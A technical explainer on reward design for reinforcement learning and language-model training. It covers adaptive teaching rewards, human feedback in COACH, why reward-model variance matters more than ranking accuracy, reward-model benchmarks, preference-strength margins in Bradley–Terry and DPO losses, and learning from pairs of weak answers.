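$$I_1(R)=\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi_L}\Big[d_T(s)\;\pi_L(a\mid s)\;\big(A_T(s,a)-\bar A_T(s)\big)\;\big(R(s,a)-\bar R(s)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_L$ is the learner's current policy and a bar means an average over the learner's own actions in that state.

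The expectation covers only what the learner currently does, so a reward for situations it never reaches contributes nothing. The factor $d_T(s)$ is how often the target policy visits the state, which gives little weight to states far from any good route. The next factor is the learner's probability of taking the action. The expectation already includes this probability, so it counts twice, and an action the learner takes 1% of the time gets a weight of one in ten thousand. The first bracket is how much better the action is than what the learner usually does in that state. The second is how much more the action would earn than usual under the designed reward. Their product is positive when the designed reward favours an action better than the learner's average or penalises one that is worse.

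A small calculation shows how the learner's state affects the result. Take a learner 3 steps from the goal, again paying 1 per step. Moving closer has an advantage of 0, standing still −1 and moving away −2. One reward pays 1 for moving closer, and another takes away 1 for moving away. If this is the only state that counts, their scores are:

| Learner's habits | Reward for moving closer | Penalty for moving away |
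| --- | --- | --- |
| Closer 10%, still 10%, away 80% | 0.034 | 0.058 |
| Closer 45%, still 45%, away 10% | 0.110 | 0.018 |

For the first learner, a penalty on its usual mistake is more informative than a reward for moving closer, which it rarely does. For the second learner, which has mostly stopped making that mistake, the reward is about six times as informative as the penalty.

### Keeping the best policy

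Neither of those rewards would be safe on its own over a whole journey. The first is the naive bonus, and under the second, standing still forever would cost nothing. Devidze and colleagues exclude such rewards with a constraint that applies to every state and action:

$$A_T^{R}(s,a)\le A_T^{\text{true}}(s,a)$$

The left side is the action's advantage under the designed reward, and the right side is its advantage under the true reward. The designed reward must make a departure from the target policy look at least as bad as it really is. The naive bonus fails this test. A learner that steps away from distance 3 and then goes to the goal collects four bonuses instead of three, an advantage of +1, but the true advantage is −2 because the detour adds two steps.

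If the target policy is best under the original reward, the constraint guarantees that it is also best under the designed reward. It also guarantees that any policy that is best under the designed reward is best under the original one. The original reward always satisfies the constraint, so the teacher always has at least one option. Adding a potential-based bonus to the original reward also satisfies it, because the bonus leaves every advantage unchanged.

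The constraint preserves the best policy for whatever reward the designer treats as the true one, even if that reward is a poor proxy for the intended goal.

### How fast such a teacher could be

Devidze and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for a simpler setting that drops this constraint and limits only the size of the rewards. The learner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward and breaks ties at random. If the target policy is optimal, the learner reaches an optimal policy in a number of rounds proportional to the number of actions, regardless of the number of states or the distance to the goal.

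The proof considers each state separately. The learner starts by choosing evenly among the actions. The teacher gives the largest possible penalty to at least the worst action, and the learner stops choosing it. The worst remaining action is now below average, so the teacher penalises it next. With four actions, three rounds are enough.

This argument works only if the teacher keeps penalising actions that the learner has already dropped, and the criterion doesn't require that. An action with zero probability has no weight in the formula, so rewarding it scores the same as penalising it. Suppose three actions have advantages of 0, −1 and −2, and the teacher goes back to rewarding whichever action the learner has dropped. The learner first drops the worst action, then drops the middle one and returns to the worst, then switches back to the middle one, and never settles on the best. Keeping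 old penalties prevents this.

The theorem also covers some teachers that are weaker than the policy they teach. The target policy needn't be optimal, as long as choosing the action with the highest advantage over it gives a nearly optimal policy.

### Two small tests

The experiments restored the constraint and used two tasks in which the true reward comes only at the end. In ROOM, the learner walks through a grid of four rooms to a goal in the far corner. One action in one cell earns a reward of 10, and everything else earns 0. In LINEK, the learner moves along a line and has to pick up a key before going to the goal, again for a single reward of 10. In both tasks, a small share of actions go wrong at random, and each attempt lasts at most 30 steps.

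The teacher couldn't set a separate reward for each cell. In ROOM, it set one reward for each of four actions in each of ten regions, and in LINEK it had to define rewards with a small decision tree. Devidze and colleagues add these limits so that people can understand the rewards, which matters when the learner is, for instance, a student playing an educational game. Potential-based bonuses generally don't fit such limits, even when their potential is very good.

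The experiments compared the adaptive rewards with three others: the original reward, one that met the constraint but was designed without regard to informativeness, and one from an earlier method that measures informativeness without considering the learner's current policy. Some tests used a single learner that began by acting at random, while others used a group of five learners prone to different mistakes. In ROOM, for example, these five had a 50% chance of taking a wrong action at certain doorways.

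Averaged over 40 runs in ROOM and 30 in LINEK, learners improved fastest with the adaptive rewards. In ROOM, the lead was clearer with the five differing learners than with the single one, as expected if the benefit comes from fitting the reward to the learner. The results are learning curves without a speed-up factor, so they show the ranking more clearly than the size of the gain.

In the main experiments, the teacher could revise the rewards every 5 training episodes. Longer gaps of up to 1,000 episodes did not harm overall performance and made the results less variable. A teacher may therefore not need to follow every change in the learner. Devidze and colleagues warn that changing rewards could still destabilise learning, and they have no theory of when this would happen.

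Both tasks are tiny, and in both the teacher knew the best policy and the exact true reward. The experiments therefore show that a teacher who has the solution can convey it faster by watching the learner, but they don't show how to find informative rewards for an unsolved problem. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, also presents a method that doesn't use an expert, in which the learner adjusts its own rewards as it trains and gives itself bonuses for exploring.

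### When people give the rewards

People who train a learner by hand adapt their rewards without any formula. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) found that the numerical feedback people give depends on how the learner currently behaves. A trainer might praise a robot the first few times it turns towards a ball, then stop once it does so reliably. The 2021 survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* calls this pattern diminishing returns.

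*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) explains that trainers may praise a mediocre action to draw the learner away from a worse one, then criticise the same action after the learner has improved. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10 points. The second action's advantage, meaning its value relative to what the learner earns on average, is about +5 for a learner that nearly always takes the first action and about −5 for one that nearly always takes the third. The praise and the criticism contradict each other if they describe the action's value, but both are correct if they describe its advantage.

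A learner that treats praise as an ordinary reward can unlearn an action it has mastered. When the praise for turning towards the ball stops, the learner's estimate of that action's value falls. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (convergent actor-critic by humans), instead uses the person's feedback as the advantage in the policy gradient. When the person gives no feedback, the advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change.

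With this kind of feedback, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, though a very different policy might be better. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to deep neural networks and treats feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour relative to what the trainer wants.

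Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, found that people tend to use rewards and punishments to signal which behaviour they want, and expect the learner to work out what they mean. Rewards given this way can create positive loops. For example, someone teaching a dog to walk along a path might praise every step forward and say nothing when it turns back. A person would understand what the praise was for, but a learner that maximises total praise would walk back and forth to earn more, much as the bicycle rode in circles.

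COACH wouldn't exploit that loop, because it doesn't add up the praise it could collect later. Praise makes the step forward more likely, and silence after a step back changes nothing. But COACH depends on the trainer keeping track of what the learner normally does. If the trainer keeps praising a passable action after the learner has found a better one, the praise makes the passable action more likely again.

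## Reward models that rank well but teach slowly

Developers who use a reward model in place of human judges usually choose it for its ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs it puts in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can order every pair correctly and still teach extremely slowly.

### Two reward models with the same ranking

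Suppose a learner has three possible answers to a prompt: a bad one it gives with probability 0.6, a passable one with probability 0.39 and an excellent one with probability 0.01. A generous reward model scores these answers 0, 0.5 and 1, while a strict one scores them 0, 0.01 and 1.

If $r$ is the reward model and $r_G$ the true reward, ranking accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}(r)=\Pr_{\{y,y'\}}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)=\operatorname{sign}\big(r_G(y)-r_G(y')\big)\Big]$$

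Only the sign of each difference counts, so both reward models have a perfect accuracy of 1. Reward variance depends on the size of the differences and on what the learner writes:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)^2\Big]$$

To compute it, draw two answers from the learner, square the gap between their rewards, average over many draws and halve the result. In the example, each pair contributes as follows:

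| Pair drawn | Probability | Contribution, generous | Contribution, strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad and passable | 0.468 | 0.0585 | 0.00002 |
| Bad and excellent | 0.012 | 0.0060 | 0.0060 |
| Passable and excellent | 0.0078 | 0.0010 | 0.0038 |
| Reward variance | | 0.065 | 0.010 |

Almost nine tenths of the variance in the generous model's scores comes from the difference between the bad answer and the passable one, because those are the answers this learner writes. The strict model gives those two answers nearly the same score.

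### A minimum learning time

Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time until the learner's average reward on a prompt has risen by $\gamma$. Razin and colleagues prove that

$$t_\gamma\ \ge\ C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The variance is that of the reward model's scores under the starting policy $\pi_{\theta_0}$, averaged over the training prompts. $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the maximum length of an answer, the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. The bound holds for both the true reward and the reward model's scores. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. In the example, switching from the generous model to the strict one makes it about 1.9 times longer.

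The proof starts from an earlier result that low reward variance makes the policy gradient small. Razin and colleagues show that low variance also limits how fast the gradient can grow. The proof needs this second result because a small gradient could otherwise grow quickly once training began.

Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, but this doesn't fix slow learning. Training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers, and when the variance is low, noise can swamp the estimate. Scaling up the rewards also scales up that noise. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling didn't change the trends, and in the main experiments they put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them. They suggest training reward models to separate good and bad answers by wider margins, but they leave open how best to raise the variance.

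The bound is a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. Accuracy doesn't guarantee it either. For a simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can teach arbitrarily more slowly than one that gets nearly every pair wrong. The accurate model gives almost the same score to every answer the learner is likely to write, while the inaccurate one scores a single good answer far above the rest, which it puts in the wrong order. With a million possible answers, the inaccurate model's accuracy could be as low as two in a million, but the learner would still quickly come to favor the good answer if it already wrote it occasionally. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models teach quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't show that accuracy is a disadvantage.

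Accuracy matters more in best-of-N sampling, which doesn't update the model. The model writes several answers, and the reward model picks one to show the user. Only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, and the generous and strict reward models would always pick the same answer.

### The perfect ranker that lost

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Paying people to judge every trained model would have been expensive, so they used a strong public reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true reward. They relabeled UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and answers, with ArmoRM and trained five reward models on the result.

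The five reward models were trained on different mixes of on-policy pairs, whose answers Pythia generated, and pairs of UltraFeedback's own answers. The on-policy pairs covered 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts. Razin and colleagues made a sixth reward model by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This kept every ranking correct but left the learner with almost no signal on those prompts.

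| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, partly shrunk | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the partly shrunk ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than training with reward models that ordered only about 66% of Pythia's answers correctly. In the first couple of epochs, a less accurate reward model did better than ArmoRM itself, although the experiment defined ArmoRM's score as the goal.

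After one epoch, reward variance correlated with the improvement in true reward at 0.834. Averaging variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.940. Accuracy alone correlated negatively, at −0.283 on Pythia's answers and −0.507 on UltraFeedback's. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so they don't show that accuracy generally hurts.

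The link was weaker in other settings. With the smaller Pythia-1B, the correlation with true improvement was 0.409 for variance and 0.892 for the combined measure. In another test, the five trained reward models had similar variances, between about 0.69 and 0.76, and the correlations fell to 0.259 and 0.286. Variance is little help in choosing a reward model when the candidates barely differ in it.

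Longer training also favoured more accurate reward models. Under the trained reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner than under ArmoRM and could then fall, as the learner began gaming the scores. The worst teachers were the reward models that did well on UltraFeedback's answers but poorly on Pythia's own. A developer who checked the reward models only on UltraFeedback's answers would have picked the one with no on-policy pairs (76.2%) over the one with only on-policy pairs (63.0%).

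### The best reward model depends on the learner

The generous model's advantage disappears with a different learner. If a learner gives the bad answer 60% of the time, the passable one 1% and the excellent one 39%, the variance is 0.236 under the generous model and 0.238 under the strict one.

The better reward model for training can also depend on the starting policy, as Razin and colleagues prove using a pair of reward models like the following. Suppose two different answers are equally excellent, and each reward model gives 1 to a different one of them and 0 to everything else. If a learner writes one of these answers 39% of the time and the other 1% of the time, its reward variance is 0.238 under the model that rewards the more frequent answer and 0.010 under the other. For a learner with these frequencies swapped, the other reward model is the better choice.

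They then trained several learners with four public reward models. The table gives each reward model's score on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy test, followed by the rise in true reward for three learners. They again used ArmoRM as a stand-in for true reward.

| | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench score | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
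| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |

RM-Tulu-V2-8B worked best for training one version of Llama-3.2-1B and was narrowly the worst for the other. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three language models, and its own scores rose the most, but it never produced the best true reward. With Pythia-1B, its scores rose by 0.474 and the true reward by only 0.108. It ordered about 64% of Pythia's answers correctly, compared with at least 70% for the other three reward models, so Pythia changed quickly but often in the wrong direction.

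### When half marks become a trap

Most of the generous model's variance comes from the 0.5 it gives a passable answer, but that score can also keep the learner from finding the excellent answer. Suppose the three answers are truly worth 0, 0.5 and 1, so the generous model is right and the strict one undervalues the passable answer. The table shows a simplified policy, with one adjustable number per answer, trained by exact gradient ascent. The time units are arbitrary.

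| Training time | True average, generous | Excellent answer, generous | True average, strict | Excellent answer, strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.205 | 1% | 0.205 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.8% | 0.21 | 1.2% |
| 80 | 0.49 | 0.4% | 0.9 | 90% |

At time 10, the generous model looks like the far better teacher. By time 80, its learner gives the passable answer 98% of the time and has almost stopped producing the excellent one. The learner's reward variance has fallen from 0.065 to 0.005 because nearly all its answers are the same. This learner takes roughly nine times as long as the strict model's learner to reach 90% excellent answers.

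Shang and colleagues found this problem when a truthful reward stalled a learner on a mediocre output. They note that in their theorem, too, the slower reward starts with the higher variance, which collapses during training. The variance of the starting policy is therefore a better guide to how soon the learner will improve than to whether it will reach the best answer.

The delay can grow without limit as the best output becomes rarer, but its guaranteed minimum grows slowly. If the best output starts with probability $p$, getting close to the best reward takes time at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$ under the truthful reward and at most proportional to $p^{-1}$ when the reward marks the mediocre output down. Making the best output a million times rarer raises the guaranteed ratio between these times by a factor of only about three, though the actual delay may be much longer.

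Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by their effect on the true reward, and by that measure the strict model's error is beneficial. Its score of 0.01 for the passable answer is below the learner's average reward of 0.0139, so only the excellent answer has a positive advantage. The passable answer may still become slightly more likely at first, because training pushes the bad answer down faster, but the learner no longer settles on it.

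An error is usually benign if the wrong score is still below the learner's average. For example, giving the bad answer 0.1 instead of 0 wouldn't lead the learner to write it more often. The exception is an error that underrates the best answer. Errors on answers that the learner almost never writes are also benign, at least for a limited time in training.

A reward model can do harm by scoring a bad answer above the best one, a familiar error that invites gaming. Shang and colleagues describe a less obvious error, in which the reward model scores a common bad answer above the learner's average. The learner can then stall at that answer, even though the best answer still has the highest score.

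The effect of partial reward also depends heavily on how similarly the network represents the answers. When a passable answer and the best one share many features, making the first more likely also makes the second more likely. If they are extremely similar, the learner may need the partial reward to reach the best answer. If their features oppose each other, the learner gets stuck more firmly on the passable answer and may never reach the best one.

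### Partial credit on real models

In the experiments on prompts with two constraints, giving half a point for each constraint met could leave Qwen3-1.7B following only the easier one. When one constraint was much easier than the other, all-or-nothing scoring taught the model both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Shang and colleagues saw Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct get stuck in a similar way with partial credit.

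Luck plays this role because a real training run samples answers instead of following the exact gradient. An answer with a 1% probability turns up in only 4% of groups of four samples, but in 62% of groups of 96, the number the researchers drew per prompt for Qwen3-1.7B. When no fully correct answer turns up, the model learns nothing from all-or-nothing scoring.

A designer can also change the reward during training. Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues on learners that almost never produce a fully correct answer. These learners did better when scoring started with partial credit and then switched to all-or-nothing than when it was all-or-nothing from the start.

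### Accuracy that allows for harmless mistakes

Standard ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally. Shang and colleagues therefore designed a harm-aware version that forgives a wrong ranking when every worse answer scores below the learner's average. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and worse answers $y_1^-,\dots,y_K^-$, the reward model passes if

$$\max_k r(y_k^-)<\max\{r(y^+),\,\bar V\}$$

where $\bar V$ is the average reward of ten answers sampled from the learner. The same reward model can therefore have different harm-aware accuracies for different learners.

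They trained four learners with each of 13 reward models and checked which measure best predicted the gain in true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually did better than standard accuracy, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A further version that gave more weight to answers the learner was likely to write didn't consistently help.

A reward model can improve one model and harm another, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show this. For example, internlm2-1.8b-reward ordered 82.8% of pairs from the training prompts correctly. It was the best of the 13 teachers for OLMo-2-1B-SFT, raising the true reward by 0.281, but it lowered the true reward of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.945. Harm-aware accuracy was almost the same for both, at 85.4% for OLMo and 85.0% for Llama, so it did little to predict the difference.

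These results also depend on which reward model serves as the ground truth. RM-Gemma-2B was the third-best teacher for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct when ArmoRM filled that role, but the second worst when a Skywork reward model did.

### What benchmarks predict

Reward-model benchmarks predict best-of-N results better than they predict training results, as expected if best-of-N depends only on ranking. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores on its test also picked better answers to maths and coding problems. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse training results.

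*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 prompts are new questions from real users, and in most categories the reward model has to find the one good answer among four. Some questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several equally good answers. On these, the benchmark score also depends on whether the gap in reward between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. A reward model that strongly preferred "red" to "green" would teach the learner an arbitrary habit.

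Scores on the new benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-N results, but Malik and colleagues describe them only as a helpful signal for PPO training. They found that training could go much worse when the reward model and the model being trained came from different model families, so they advise against simply choosing the highest-scoring reward model.

Shang and colleagues' results support that advice. For both Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-SFT, the reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score (84.1) was the second-worst of the 13 teachers, and the one with the lowest listed score (30.6) was the second-best. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain in true reward when it was measured on RewardBench 2's examples instead of the training prompts. Their runs used small learners and treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward, but they show that a general ranking can be badly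 wrong for a particular training run.

A more specialised test, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), measures whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models correlated only moderately (0.37) with their ranking after PPO training. The correlations for two earlier personalised tests were 0.03 and 0.14.

A judge's accuracy also may not reveal its reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI judges that write an explanation before choosing between answers. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B scored within a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. The paper then used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

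Lai and colleagues traced the difference to correct verdicts with bad reasons. In their example, a user has just given a terrible presentation, and a judge rightly prefers the sympathetic reply but gives its bullet points as the reason. A learner can satisfy that judge by adding bullet points to anything. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts and Qwen3-14B for 40%. The two were almost equally accurate on this data, but when a verdict counted only if its reasons were also right, Qwen3-14B scored 44.5% and RRM-32B 30.6%. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and checked the judges against them, so the score partly measures agreement with Gemini.

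Training a judge on its verdicts alone can make this problem worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding the judge only when both its verdict and its reasons were right brought that share down to 29.2% and raised accuracy to 76.3%.

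## Comparisons with contrast and graded margins

A reward model learns its scores from comparisons, so how far apart it places two answers depends on what the comparisons record and how training uses them. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning the results of paired contests into ratings. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

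$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 about 73% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training lowers the loss $\mathcal L$ by widening the gap in favour of the preferred answer. The update weight for each pair is $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$. It is 0.73 when the reward model scores the preferred answer one point lower than the other, 0.5 when the two tie and 0.27 when it scores the preferred answer one point higher.

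Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, relies on a known result about a policy that maximises reward while paying a penalty $\beta$ for drifting from a reference model. The best such policy reveals the reward it was trained on: the reward of an answer equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so this term cancels, which leaves a loss on the policy itself:

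$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}\Big)$$

If training has doubled the probability of A and halved the probability of B, the gap is $\beta\log 4$, or about $1.39\beta$. The update weight works as before. When Rafailov and colleagues left it out, the language model could degenerate.

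Both losses use only the difference between the two answers' scores, so DPO can lower its loss while making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster.

The verdict "A beats B" leaves out how much better A is. The Bradley–Terry model infers this from how often people choose A. Suppose 90% of people prefer an answer without a typo to one with it, and 90% prefer the right dose of a drug to a wrong one. The model assigns both pairs the same difference in quality. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) makes this objection and adds that most data sets compare any two answers only once, so they don't show how often people prefer one to the other. In its experiments, the Bradley–Terry model also poorly predicted the strength of preference that people reported directly.

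### Llama 2 and the required gap

Meta's report on its open chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), describes an early large-scale attempt to record those strengths. Annotators chose the better of two answers and marked it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta then subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap, with a larger margin for a stronger preference:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)-m\big)$$

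With a margin $m$, the update weight becomes $\sigma(m-\text{gap})$. At a gap of 1, the weight is 0.27 without a margin. A margin of 1 raises it to 0.5, the same weight that tied answers would get without a margin. A margin of 3 raises it to 0.88, and the weight then doesn't fall to 0.27 until the gap reaches 4.

Meta tested two sets of margins on its helpfulness reward model. The small set ran from 1 down to 0 and the large set from 3 down to 0. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that the reward model put in the right order.

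| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margins | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margins | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Adding margins raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on clear pairs and by about half a point overall. On the closest pairs, where guessing would score 50%, large margins did slightly worse than none. Close pairs also became more common as the chat model improved, because annotators were choosing between two good answers. The margin for such pairs is zero, so the method affected a shrinking share of the comparisons.

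Margins also had the side effect of pushing scores towards two extremes, and larger margins did so more strongly. Wider gaps can raise reward variance, which helps a learner get started, but scores in two clusters do little to distinguish the answers within each cluster. *Llama 2* warns that PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the reward distribution.

### Later tests of preference strength

Researchers have since tried other ways to use the same grades. Scaled Bradley–Terry multiplies the loss by the grade, as if a strong preference appeared in the data three times. The soft-label method turns each grade into a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest, and trains the reward model to match it. The table shows the update weight for a pair with the top grade.

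| Current gap | Plain | Margin of 3 | Scaled by 3 | Soft label of 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 | −0.03 |

Scaling speeds up the early updates and then has less effect, while the margin continues to widen the gap. The soft label sets a target gap of about 2.9 and reduces larger gaps toward it.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared three of these losses on about 7,000 pairs, using a 70-billion-parameter model. The plain, margin and scaled losses scored 91.5, 91.5 and 92.7 on RewardBench, and 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7 when the reward model had first learned to predict helpfulness ratings. The corresponding versions of DPO nearly tied, scoring 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests with a margin of error of about 3 points.

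The human grades in Wang and colleagues' data were also noisy. Agreement among annotators on direction and strength was only 0.489, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept the three most similar grades for each pair and dropped pairs without a clear preference.

Grades have helped more when they were exact and pairs were scarce. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) added a margin to DPO that grows with the difference between the answers' scores. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the scores, so the strength of each preference was known. Among the runs that no other run beat on both reward and closeness to the starting model, all used the offset with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% did with 7,500. In a similar test on toxic text, the share using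 the offset was 100% with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs and 57% with 10,000.

The benefit of margins seems to shrink with more data, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin for this reason. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) tried several losses and got its best average, 93.8, from the plain loss. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that adding margins to strongly preferred pairs, whose scores were already far apart, brought only minor gains, but adding them to all the data worked better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that training on preference strength has not become standard practice.

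Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that the earlier methods failed to model how people assign grades. Their reward model learns thresholds that divide the possible reward gaps into one interval per grade. Suppose the thresholds above zero are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and "better" covers gaps from 1.5 to 3. For a pair with a gap of 2, the probability of that grade is $\sigma(3-2)-\sigma(1.5-2)$, or about 35%. Training raises the probability of the grade the annotator gave, so it penalises gaps that are too wide as well as those that are too narrow.

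The main version of this method had the best average in 7 of 12 combinations of data set, model and benchmark, and older methods did in 4. In a closer comparison with the plain loss, it cut errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282. The average size of an error fell from 3.8 points to 0.5, though the two reward models may use different scales. On new pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Shifting every training label by one grade barely changed its RewardBench average. Afsharrad and colleagues attribute this to the thresholds, which can absorb such shifts, but it may also mean that fine distinctions between grades add little to ranking.

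Most of these studies measured whether the reward model ordered pairs correctly. But grades are meant to improve the size of the gaps between rewards, and Razin and colleagues showed that learners can improve at very different speeds under reward models that produce the same ordering. A fairer test would train the same learner with each reward model and measure the true reward the learner achieves.

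### Two weak answers and a stronger learner

The contrast between two answers can be useful even when neither is worth imitating. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained to follow instructions but had not yet had preference training. The standard Tülu 3 recipe collects answers from strong models and has GPT-4o pick the best, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead took every preferred answer from one small model and every rejected answer from an even smaller one, and assumed, without using a judge, that the larger model's answer was better.

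| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Tülu's average after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Standard Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

These are averages over 11 benchmarks. The best weak pairs matched the standard recipe, although GPT-4o rated their preferred answers at 3.98 out of 5 and those in the standard data at 4.44. Training on weak pairs also worked on another open model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 with its own standard preference data.

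In a separate experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with a score of 63.9. Training it to imitate preferred answers from weaker models lowered the score to 56.1, but training it with DPO to prefer the same answers to worse ones raised the score to 64.5. Training it to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family raised the score to 64.3, while training it on the reversed pairs lowered the score to 63.2.

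Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the true one. Training on pairs moves the learner along the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's, which cancels the errors they share.

For example, let the true direction be (1, 0). The learner points along (0.8, 0.6) and is about 80% accurate. The stronger teacher, (0.6, 0.8), is about 70% accurate, and the weaker one, (0, 1), is at chance. Imitating the stronger teacher would lower the learner's accuracy towards 70%. Subtracting the weaker teacher from the stronger one gives (0.6, −0.2), and adding this difference to the learner once gives (1.4, 0.4), which is about 91% accurate. Adding it three times gives (2.6, 0), a perfect classifier. Adding it more times overshoots, and accuracy falls towards 90%.

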